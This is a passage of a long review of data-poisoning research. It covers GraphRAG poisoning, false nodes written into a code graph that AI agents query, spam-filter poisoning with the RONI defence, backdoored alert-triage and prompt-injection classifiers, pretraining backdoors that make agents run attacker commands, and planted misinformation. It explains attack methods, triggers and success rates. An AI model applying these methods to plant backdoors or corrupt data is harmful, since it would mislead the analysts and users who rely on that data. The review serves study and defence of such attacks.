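Research on GraphRAG covers the missing step. In GraphRAG, a form of retrieval-augmented generation, a language model first turns a collection of documents into a knowledge graph. The system splits the text into chunks, extracts entities and relations from each, merges the results, and summarises groups of closely connected entities. To answer a question, it finds the entities most similar to the question and passes their relations and summaries to a language model, which writes the answer. The search uses embeddings of the text, but the facts stay in readable form.

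*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first tested PoisonedRAG, an attack designed for ordinary document retrieval that adds text containing a wrong answer for each targeted question. Out of about 300 questions on cyber security, PoisonedRAG produced wrong answers to 97.4% in a plain RAG system and 68.4% in GraphRAG. *KEPo* (2026), which used medical text and stories, reports that the success of older attacks fell by up to 80% on GraphRAG.

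Liang and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. The language model that builds the graph may drop a false statement, or follow the genuine text when it reads both together. The system also favours entities with many connections when it collects relations, and an entity that appears only in the planted text has few.

Their own attack, GragPoison, was built to overcome both obstacles. It plants a false relation that several answers depend on, rather than planting an answer directly. Their example is the malware Stuxnet, which uses a technique called DLL injection. An attacker who replaces this with another technique, process hollowing, spoils the answers to both "How to mitigate the malware Stuxnet?" and "How to detect the malware Stuxnet?". To avoid openly contradicting the genuine text, the planted text describes the change as a recent update to the malware. Additional false statements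 connect the new technique to other entities so that it doesn't look isolated.

This raised the success rate on the security questions to 96.4%, and to 95.0% when the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer. Poison written with the small open model Llama 3.1-8B worked as well as poison written with GPT-4o. Answers to questions that the attacker did not target stayed the same. In a version of the test where the attacker knew the graph behind each question, the success rate was 98.2%, but it fell by 33 points when the poison did not claim that something had recently changed. This is a particular problem for threat intelligence, because attackers do change their methods and an honest report of a change would look much like the poison.

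The attacker in the main experiment could not see the graph or the existing documents, and only added text. This attacker resembles a person with a blog much more than the ROAR attacker does. However, the attacker knew the questions in advance, and the researchers put the poisoned text straight into the collection, so the results don't show how much of it would get past a crawler's list of approved sites.

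Liang and colleagues also tested several simple defences, and none of them helped much on the security questions. Rewording the question made no difference, since the same entities come up either way. Letting the language model draw on its own knowledge reduced the attack's success rate by less than one percentage point. A perplexity test could not distinguish GPT-4o's poison from genuine text. Labelling each paragraph with a trust score worked best, cutting the success rate from 89.2% to 45.7%. However, that result was on general-knowledge questions, and the researchers themselves had given the poisoned paragraphs the lower score.

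An attacker may be able to poison a graph by changing a few words in existing documents, as somebody might do on Wikipedia, without adding new ones. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two such attacks in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*. The first rewrites passages about a chosen entity, and it succeeded for 93.1% of the targeted questions after changing 48 of 94,496 words. The second makes pronouns and names ambiguous, so that the software splits one entity into separate nodes. Changing 60 of 134,072 words this way reduced the accuracy of the answers from 95% to 50%.

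These texts included *The Little Prince* and encyclopedia pages on financial crises, so the numbers may not apply to threat reports. But a threat graph would miss connections in the same way if it put Cozy Bear and APT29, two names for one group, in separate nodes.

### Writing false data straight into the graph

All the GraphRAG attacks work only if the extraction step carries the false claim into the graph. In *Oracle Poisoning* (May 2026), Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues skipped this step and wrote directly to the database. They targeted a production graph of about 42 million nodes that describes software code, such as which function calls which. AI agents, here language models that can use tools, query the graph through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data.

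In the main scenario, the researchers added three nodes that formed a chain from a web request to a database. The middle node represented a function that cleans user input to prevent SQL injection, an attack in which the input contains database commands. No such function existed in the code. Before the change, the agent reported that it could not confirm any protection. Afterwards, it traced the chain and concluded that the risk appeared to be mitigated. This conclusion was reasonable given the data it had received. The researchers had permission for the test and deleted their nodes afterwards.

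They then compared nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 30 trials each. The model itself called a graph tool, which returned the poisoned chain whatever the query was. One of the 270 trials timed out, and the models accepted the false claim in the other 269. A repeat with a live poisoned database gave consistent results, and a scenario with a fake software package misled the models in all 270 trials.

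The count of 269 includes six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 30 replies that accepted the claim with caveats, which the researchers first marked as mixed. Without those six, the model accepted the claim in 80% of trials, and the total is 263 out of 269.

The wording of the question made a larger difference. The models had to answer yes or no to whether SQL injection was mitigated. When the researchers asked for an analysis of the function's security instead, acceptance fell steeply. The table shows this and other variations for three of the models, with 10 to 30 trials for each figure:

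| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question, suspicious function name | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Yes-or-no question, reasonable name but other warning signs | 32% | 30% | 15% |
| Yes-or-no question, convincing name and details | 100% (80% strict) | 100% | 100% |
| Open-ended question | 3% | 7% | 55% |
| Second tool that searches the source code | 0% | 25% | 0% |

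So the models could reject false data, but they judged it by how plausible it looked, much as the professionals who read the fake threat reports had done. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues argue that people most often use such an agent by asking it a yes-or-no question, but they give no usage data. The way the data arrived also mattered for some models. GPT-5.1 rejected the false chain every time it appeared as text in the user's message, and accepted it every time a tool returned it. Safety testers who paste poisoned data into a chat could therefore miss the problem.

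The last row of the table suggests a practical defence, which is to let the agents search the source code as well. When they could, they found that the function did not exist and usually reported the contradiction. Telling the models in their instructions to verify all tool results had no effect. A follow-up message asking whether an attacker might have planted that specific function worked in at least 96.7% of trials, but a defender would have to know which function to ask about. A general request to reconsider was useless because it made the models doubt genuine data as often as planted data.

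Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues did not test a threat-intelligence graph but list doing so as future work. An agent that queries a threat graph to find out whether an address is safe would be in a similar position, but it would often have nothing as authoritative as source code to check the answer against.

The attacker also differs in having write access to the graph. Someone who only publishes a false report cannot control what the software extracts from it, but write access lets an attacker choose the exact link and alter or delete genuine entries. In one scenario, the researchers changed only the properties of an existing function, marking it as reviewed and safe. The three models they tested accepted the change in nearly every trial, even when they could see the earlier values, because it looked like an ordinary update.

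Getting such access normally takes an insider, a stolen login or a compromised supplier. In the system the researchers tested, an attacker needed less, because the agents' tools shared one database account with write permission. Making that account read-only closes this route with little downside, and works the same for every model. It would not have kept out the fake SolarWinds report, because the extraction software needs write permission.

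## Email that trains a spam filter to reject legitimate mail

A fake threat report does damage only if a person or a program accepts its claims, but an attacker can also damage a defence with text that everybody recognises as junk. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that adding obvious spam to the training data of SpamBayes, a free filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times, made it reject legitimate mail. The attack is old, but SpamBayes is simple enough that a reader can work out the damage with a pocket calculator, which is impossible with a neural network.

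### The retraining loop

Spam keeps changing, so a spam filter has to keep learning. Nelson and colleagues imagine an organisation that retrains SpamBayes about once a week on all the mail its users have received. The attacker sends an email full of ordinary words, and the victim correctly labels it as spam. At the next retraining, the filter counts every word in it as a sign of spam. Legitimate emails that contain those words then get higher spam scores.

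The attacker in this study can write anything in the body of an email but has little control over the headers, and every attack email is labelled as spam in the training data. These limits are strict, and they make the attack close to clean-label poisoning in NIST's taxonomy. Careful labelling doesn't prevent the attack, because the labels are already correct. Some users retrain only on the filter's mistakes, but the attacker may be able to poison their training data too, by sending emails that the current filter misclassifies. The researchers did not consider a user who checks the training data and removes strange messages.

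*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) discusses a claim by the email security company Postini that innocent words could help spam through a filter, and that users who corrected the error would train the filter to treat those words as signs of spam. That second effect was a by-product for a spammer trying to reach the inbox, but Nelson and colleagues later made it the purpose of the attack. They suggest that a spammer might want users to lose so much legitimate mail that they switch the filter off, or that a company bidding for a contract might want the filter to block its competitors' bids.

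### How 100 emails change the score of a word

SpamBayes breaks each email into tokens, which are mostly words, and gives each word w a score:

P(w) = N_H n_S / (N_H n_S + N_S n_H)

N_H and N_S are the numbers of legitimate and spam messages in the training data, and n_H and n_S are the numbers of each that contain w. A score near 0 indicates legitimate mail and a score near 1 indicates spam.

Suppose a company trains the filter on 5,000 messages of each kind (the counts are invented). The word "meeting" appears in 200 legitimate messages and 20 spam messages. The name of a small supplier appears in 10 legitimate messages and one spam message. An attacker then sends 100 emails that contain both words:

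```
"meeting" before:   5,000 × 20  / (5,000 × 20  + 5,000 × 200) = 0.09
"meeting" after:    5,000 × 120 / (5,000 × 120 + 5,100 × 200) = 0.37
supplier before:    5,000 × 1   / (5,000 × 1   + 5,000 × 10)  = 0.09
supplier after:     5,000 × 101 / (5,000 × 101 + 5,100 × 10)  = 0.91
```

Both words started with the same score, but "meeting" had appeared in 200 legitimate messages and the supplier's name in only ten. Rare words therefore become spam indicators first, much as obscure groups are probably the easiest to move in a threat graph. Words that the attacker leaves out get very slightly less spam-like scores, because N_S has grown and their own spam counts have not.

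SpamBayes then smooths the score, so that a word seen only once or twice does not count as strong evidence:

f(w) = s/(s + n) · x + n/(s + n) · P(w)

Here n is the number of training messages that contain w, x is the score the filter assumes for an unknown word, and s sets how much weight that assumed score gets. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, a word that has appeared in only one message, which was spam, scores 0.75 instead of 1.

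Smoothing hardly slows this attack, since the attacker's own emails increase n. The score for the supplier's name still rises from 0.13 to 0.90. A word the filter has never seen starts at 0.5, and 100 attack emails raise its score to 0.995. A new customer's name could therefore count as near-certain evidence of spam in the customer's first email.

### From word scores to a lost message

To judge a message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 words whose scores are furthest from 0.5 and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the scores by Fisher's method, a standard way to pool the results of independent statistical tests:

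```
I = (1 + A − B) / 2
A = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln f(w))
B = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln(1 − f(w)))
```

F is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution, with two degrees of freedom for each word used. When most words have high scores, A approaches 1 and B approaches 0, so the message score I approaches 1. By default, the filter labels a message legitimate if its score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" if it is in between.

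Continuing the example, take a legitimate email in which ten words count. Some are as common as "meeting" and the rest are as rare as the supplier's name:

| Rare words among the ten | Score before | Score after | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.001 | 0.24 | unsure |
| 3 | below 0.001 | 0.69 | unsure |
| 5 | below 0.001 | 0.92 | spam |

Nelson and colleagues consider labelling legitimate mail "unsure" nearly as bad as labelling it "spam". If the filter moves unsure messages to a separate folder, users have to search that folder or risk missing legitimate mail. If it leaves them in the inbox, users have to sort the legitimate mail from the unsure spam themselves.

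Adding a word to an attack email does not change the scores of the other words, apart from the small effect of the larger spam count. The researchers argue that raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. An attacker therefore loses nothing by adding more words. An attacker who knows only that the victim writes in English can send a whole dictionary, and one who knows roughly what a particular email will say can send just the words it is likely to contain.

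### Flooding the filter, or hiding one email

Nelson and colleagues tested both versions on a public collection of 92,189 emails, built around emails from the energy company Enron. For the broad version, the dictionary attack, they used training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. One word list was an English dictionary with 98,568 entries, and another held the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the Usenet list made the filter mislabel 36% of legitimate mail. The dictionary did less harm because it lacks slang and common misspellings.

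In later tests, the same team used smaller training sets of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% poison, and reported how the filter labelled legitimate mail:

| Attack | Legitimate | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

Nobody could send an email with every possible word, so the last row is a theoretical limit.

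The 1% is a share of messages, and the attack emails are far longer than ordinary ones. When the Usenet emails made up 2% of messages, they contained 6.4 times as many tokens as the 10,000 original messages combined. By that figure, an ordinary email had about 290 tokens and an attack email 90,000. A limit on message size would stop the attack in this form. The researchers expect that attackers could adapt, but shorter emails would make the attack much weaker. With 300-word emails, an attacker would need 300 of them to include each Usenet word once, and 30,000 to include each one a hundred times.

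The focused attack needs far fewer words because it targets a single expected email. In tests on 20 target emails, the attacker guessed each word with a fixed probability and added spam containing the guessed words to a training set of 5,000 messages. With 100 attack emails (2% of the original total) and half of the words guessed, the filter mislabelled the target 32% of the time. With 300 attack emails and 30% of the words guessed, 60% of the targets changed label. The paper gives the 300 emails as 16% of the training mail, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6%.

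The attacker did much better in the later tests. With half of the words guessed and only 1% poison, about 94% of targets failed to reach the inbox. The rates evidently depend on the set-up, so they are a poor guide to other mail systems. Both rounds show that an attacker can hide an email without knowing its full text. A bid that follows a standard template, from a company whose products and staff are public, would be fairly easy to guess.

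### Rejecting messages that make the filter worse

The team's main defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new message before the filter learns from it. The defender trains one filter on 20 messages from the existing mail and a second on the same 20 plus the new one. Both filters then sort 50 other messages whose labels are known. The defender runs this test with five random samples and discards the new message if it causes too many extra errors on average.

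A message with 90,000 words has an obvious effect on a filter trained on only 20 others. In the 2008 test, each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter correctly accepted by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between the two values caught every dictionary email and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

RONI was much weaker against the focused attack. An email that contains the words of one future bid does little harm to 50 unrelated messages, so the test has nothing to detect. The later tests show how often the target still reached the inbox:

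| Share of target's words guessed | No defence | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

RONI removed only a quarter of the attack emails even when the attacker knew every word. It removed a smaller share when the attacker guessed the words poorly, probably because those emails shared fewer words with the test messages.

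The RONI defence also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. In the later tests, it discarded about 3% of ordinary training mail, and the share of legitimate messages that the filter accepted fell from 97% to 95%. Spam detection improved from 80% to 87%, so some of the discarded messages may have been making spam harder to detect. Training took around a hundred times as long, although the team had not tried to make the code fast. RONI may also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which the filter most needs to learn from, because they look unlike the old kind.

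The researchers also tried adjusting the thresholds of 0.15 and 0.9 to fit the poisoned scores. The filter no longer labelled legitimate mail as spam, but with 1% poison it labelled almost all spam "unsure", leaving the user to sort it.

RONI assumes that the defender already has mostly clean mail to test against. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) distinguishes this case, in which only the new batch is suspect, from a filter's first training, in which attack messages may be mixed in from the start. The paper describes the second case as harder and presents its method as the first successful defence known to its authors. A 2025 review, *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, describes the focused attack as a persistent challenge.

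### Alert logs and fine-tuned language models

Many newer defences are also retrained repeatedly, including the tweet classifier that Shafee and colleagues poisoned. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes detectors that operators build or periodically refresh from archived logs. Such a detector learns what normal operation looks like, so an attacker whose activity is archived as normal may change what the detector treats as normal. The paper notes that researchers have mostly studied detectors that learn continuously and have paid less attention to poisoned archives. It uses industrial measurements rather than text, but detectors could be retrained on archived text logs in the same way.

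Unlike the SpamBayes attackers, who wanted the filter to block too much, recent attackers usually want the defence to miss something malicious, which often requires a false label in the training data. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026), a paper on network traffic, assumes an attacker who can insert a trigger into the training data and change the label from malicious to benign. The attacker might upload a poisoned dataset to a public site such as Kaggle, imitate a genuine dataset on another site, or bribe people at a data-labelling company. All of these are harder than sending an email, and the paper acknowledges that planting a backdoor in an intrusion detector is considered challenging.

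*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) applies the same method to text, in a classifier that detects prompt injection. The attacker copies k examples of real injections, puts a trigger phrase in front of each, labels the copies "benign" and adds them to the n clean examples. All the clean examples stay in the training set, so the classifier can still learn to recognise ordinary injections. The attacker later starts an injection with the trigger phrase, hoping the classifier will label it benign.

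Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, tested a similar attack on language models that sort security alerts. In their scenario, a security team downloads a fine-tuned model because it does better on a benchmark than the one they have, without knowing that somebody has trained it to ignore a user called Alice. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, on short synthetic alerts about suspicious programs. The clean dataset had 1,000 alerts, 850 benign and 150 malicious. The poisoned one added 100 malicious alerts from Alice with the label "benign", and they kept another 100 for testing:

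| Model | Accuracy on ordinary alerts | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, before fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama, clean data | 96% | 20% |
| Llama, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen, before fine-tuning | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen, clean data | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen call this a perfect, reliable backdoor, and point out that the poisoned models were still far more accurate than the original ones. But 85% of the alerts are benign, so a model that dismissed every alert would score about 85% on data like these, slightly more than the poisoned models did. The paper does not report how many malicious alerts from other users the poisoned models dismissed, so they may have become more likely to dismiss malicious alerts from everyone, with Alice as only the most extreme case. The clean Qwen model already dismissed 71% of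 her alerts, so the Llama result, a rise from 20% to 100%, is better evidence that the poison worked.

The attacker here also controls the labels and a large share of the data, about 9% of the poisoned set. An attacker who can only cause alerts, by running programs on a company's computers, would need analysts to mark the malicious alerts as harmless. This could happen if a team routinely closes noisy alerts without investigating them and then trains on the closed tickets, but the experiment does not test it.

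A drop in accuracy does not prove poisoning either. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) reports that filters built from the language models GPT-2 and BERT missed considerably more spam when they were trained on text messages and then tested on email. The paper suggests that text-message spam may use only some of the tricks found in email spam.

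Conversely, a poisoned model may show almost no drop in performance. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (*Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, 2026) report planting backdoors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data, or one record in 100,000, while performance on clean inputs stayed nearly normal. The records were network flows, which summarise connections between computers, so the figure may not apply to text. A RONI-style test on ordinary examples would probably miss such a backdoor, since it does no harm until the trigger appears. To detect backdoors, Spelter and colleagues make small, constrained changes to the inputs to find features that a trigger might use, and compare the suspect model's behaviour with that of a distilled baseline model.

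## Planted documents in a language model's training data

The spam filter and the alert classifiers learned from an organisation's own records, so an attacker had to get material into those records. Language models learn mostly from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to describe the attacker's task as poisoning a fixed share of the training data, often 0.1%, which for a large model is more text than most attackers could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that about 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor, which made the model write gibberish, in every size of model they tried. There is less evidence on the harder question of whether planted text can teach a model a false claim that it then reasons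 from.

### From a web page to the weights

Developers first pretrain a language model on billions of tokens of text, mostly from web crawls, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples. They usually start with sample questions and good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and may then reward the answers they prefer. A security team can train the model further on threat reports or labelled alerts. Outsiders can get text into the pretraining data just by publishing it online, while fine-tuning data usually comes from a narrower set of sources, such as contractors and public datasets.

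*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways an attacker can tamper with pretraining data. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pages separately. An attacker who buys an expired domain on the list can change what later developers receive. Other datasets use periodic snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia. An attacker can make a false edit just before a snapshot, which keeps the edit even if an editor soon reverts it.

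Souly and colleagues cite the 2023 team's estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, and say that this would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training dataset. The second figure looks too high, because it would require Wikipedia to supply about 4% of Dolma. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in a later version of Dolma. Tokens and documents are different units, but that probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

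Graf and colleagues studied a less selective route, which is to post comments on ordinary web pages. They looked for comment sections in 181,857 crawled pages, replaced real comments with planted ones in saved copies, and ran the results through the text extraction and filters that developers of an open model had used:

```
page has a comment section:         3.4%
comment survives text extraction:   71.9%
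page passes the filters:            5.5%
all three:                          0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013
attempts needed for 250 documents:  250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000
```

Software could make 190,000 attempts to post comments. But the researchers did not post on live sites, where spam protection would block some comments, and other developers use different filters. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, so nobody has shown that 250 comments of that length would have the same effect.

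### One count, very different fractions

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They usually used about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. To check whether the amount of clean text mattered for a model of a given size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of data. They ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models.

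Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger string, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. To test each model, the researchers had it continue 300 ordinary texts, with and without the trigger at the end. They compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations, since gibberish has a high perplexity. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

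With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. Since the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, 250 of them contained 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of the training data that was, and how many documents an attacker would have needed to supply 0.1%:

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
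|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

Poisoned documents made up a share of the training data about 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, but the attack worked equally well. A larger training set therefore gave no protection, and it gives an attacker more places to plant the documents.

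One likely reason is that a made-up trigger string appears only in the poisoned documents, however much clean text the developer adds. In the attack on the spam filter, by contrast, legitimate emails that used the word "meeting" slowed the attack. Pages that give the true version could similarly counteract a false claim about a well-known subject, so the constant count may not apply to such claims.

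To test another behaviour, the researchers took an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, halfway through its pretraining, and trained it to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended far more on their number than on their share. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

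They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. So 90 poisoned examples could be 9% of the data or 0.09%. The researchers fitted a formula to these results, with n for the total number of examples and β for the poisoned ones:

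success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

As β grows, 0.9^β shrinks towards zero, which pushes the success rate towards 1 for any realistic n. By this formula, if the number of examples rises from 1,000 to 100,000, an attacker needs only about a sixth more poison to reach an 80% success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

These experiments give a security team little evidence about false intelligence. An analyst would notice if an assistant answered in gibberish, and would not block a supplier because of it. An attacker who used the name of a piece of malware as the trigger might make an assistant useless on any report that mentions it, but the model would not learn anything false about the malware. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, well below the size of leading commercial models, and nobody has published a replication at that scale.

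### Whether the behaviour survives later training

The researchers also did not turn the 72 models into assistants, and later training might have removed the backdoor. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, more pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. Examples of German questions with English answers reduced it almost to zero, and about 100 such examples brought the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%. Those examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, though, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor may not include the right ones.

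In their review of earlier work, Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that clean training is not enough to remove a backdoor. Later experiments suggest that this depends on the behaviour the backdoor triggers. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that clean training did not remove. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained them on clean data to work as agents that type commands on a computer. The trigger was supposed to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choice.

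The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary company name in a file path, which the victim's own computer could supply. The table shows the share of test prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command, after all the later training:

| Model size | Rare string | Ordinary file path |
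|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

Counting an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts works makes it look more reliable than it is on any single attempt. A score of 92.7% is compatible with an attack that works only about 8% of the time. That rate may be enough for an attacker who can wait while many people use the agent.

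The model rarely produced the command right after pretraining. It began to do so once supervised fine-tuning had taught it how to issue commands, so testing it before fine-tuning could have missed the backdoor. The finished agents performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never produced the command without the trigger.

Hu and colleagues also found that documents stating the rule in prose, in the style of a manual or a note on a software change, usually worked better than sample conversations demonstrating it. A filter that looks for planted conversations would miss such documents. Most of the tests used 100 million poisoned tokens, more than 200 times as many as the gibberish attack. The 4-billion-parameter model still produced the command in some cases with 500,000 poisoned tokens (0.0005%), close to the 420,000 used in the gibberish attack.

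Planted opinions faded much more after clean fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. When this text made up 0.1% of the data, the models preferred the favoured brand about 19 to 21 percentage points more often than clean models did. After clean fine-tuning, the difference fell to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

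The larger models kept more of the backdoor in one study and less of the planted opinion in the other. Clean fine-tuning may change how a model answers ordinary questions about brands without affecting a rule that applies only to unusual file paths. But the two studies also used different models, fine-tuning data and measures of success, so this explanation is a guess. Neither study tested a model as large as the 13-billion-parameter model.

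### False claims without a trigger

A poisoned claim needs no trigger if the attacker wants everyone who asks to get the wrong answer. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this with medical text in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025). According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, they put misinformation into 0.001% of the training data, and harmful completions rose by 4.8%. Clinicians judged the completions without knowing which model wrote them. The models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

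This experiment is better evidence on false beliefs than the gibberish experiment, since a patient or doctor could plausibly believe the output. But the effect was much smaller, and it concerned passages of text, not decisions based on them. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.001% is 2.6 million tokens, about six times as many as in the 250 documents. The experiment does not show whether the same number of false articles would work on a larger dataset.

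In the supplementary material, Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in The Pile, a public training dataset. Terms for common conditions such as depression and stroke appeared most often, and the names of specific medications were among the rarest. The rare subjects are probably the easiest to poison, as in the threat graph and the spam filter.

An attacker has repeated chances to poison a model that keeps training on new text. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, found that more than 55% of answers changed from true to false when half or more of the material on the tested facts was false. The change was abrupt, and the models' general performance did not decline much, although their commonsense reasoning got worse. To supply half of the new text on a subject, an attacker would need to choose an obscure one.

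In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether a model that states a falsehood also acts on it. They trained eight models on statements that gave countries the wrong capitals, such as Berlin for France, with 1,000 statements for each country. Control models received the same training with the true capitals.

The models then had to help find a capital among eight cities. A simple program asked seven yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" and picked the city that best matched the answers. The questions overlap in such a way that one wrong answer cannot change the choice. The table shows four of the models:

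| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | Picks false capital: control → poisoned | Picks true capital: control → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

When asked directly, the poisoned models preferred the false capital almost every time, but the false capital seldom won the game. Part of the difference comes from the program, which tolerates a wrong answer. But even on one question that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest poisoned model gave the answer that fit the false capital only 42% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for clean models. A success rate based on direct questions would therefore exaggerate how much the falsehood affected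 the models' other answers.

A model that named the true capital when asked directly could still choose the false one in a game. In a test with half as many false statements, the smallest model still answered the direct question correctly in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice changed from the true capital to the false one. When Gemma stopped choosing the true capital, it mostly chose cities other than the false one, since a mixture of true and false answers can point to a city that nobody planted.

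Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation from Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, which claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires they believed were deliberately lit. The researchers trained a model on 100 passages from the posts, mixed into background text, and then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings.

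In 15 of 36 answers, the poisoned models claimed that there had been arson arrests. Models trained on corrected posts made the claim in three answers, and those trained only on background text made it in one. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183, so a check for that number would have missed the other eight. In a further test, the words "arrests for arson" produced the false claim even when the training text gave the correct count of 24. Similarly, a threat report could give a correct internet address but a false account of who uses it, and checking the address would not reveal the error.

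### Poisoned reasoning examples

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers train them on worked examples. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attacker who uploads a dataset of such examples to a public repository. The examples contain valid reasoning and correct answers, but the attacker has inserted the adversarial behaviour into the reasoning. Models trained on them do well on standard benchmarks but produce the attacker's chosen output on certain other tasks. This is a form of clean-label poisoning, so checking every answer in the dataset would reveal no errors.

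*Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) reports less success with a related attack that altered only the reasoning. Some models reasoned through the planted logic, but most of them then gave an answer that did not follow from it. The paper suggests that the written reasoning had little influence on the final answer. This protects against the attack, but it also makes the reasoning less reliable for an analyst trying to find out why a model dismissed an alert.

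The results don't necessarily conflict, because the attacks require the model to carry over different things. Both attacks require a team to choose and download the poisoned dataset. A small security team that fine-tunes an open model could plausibly do this, much like the case of the downloaded model that ignored Alice, but it is a different problem from a web crawler finding a false blog post.

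### What chatbots learned and what they looked up

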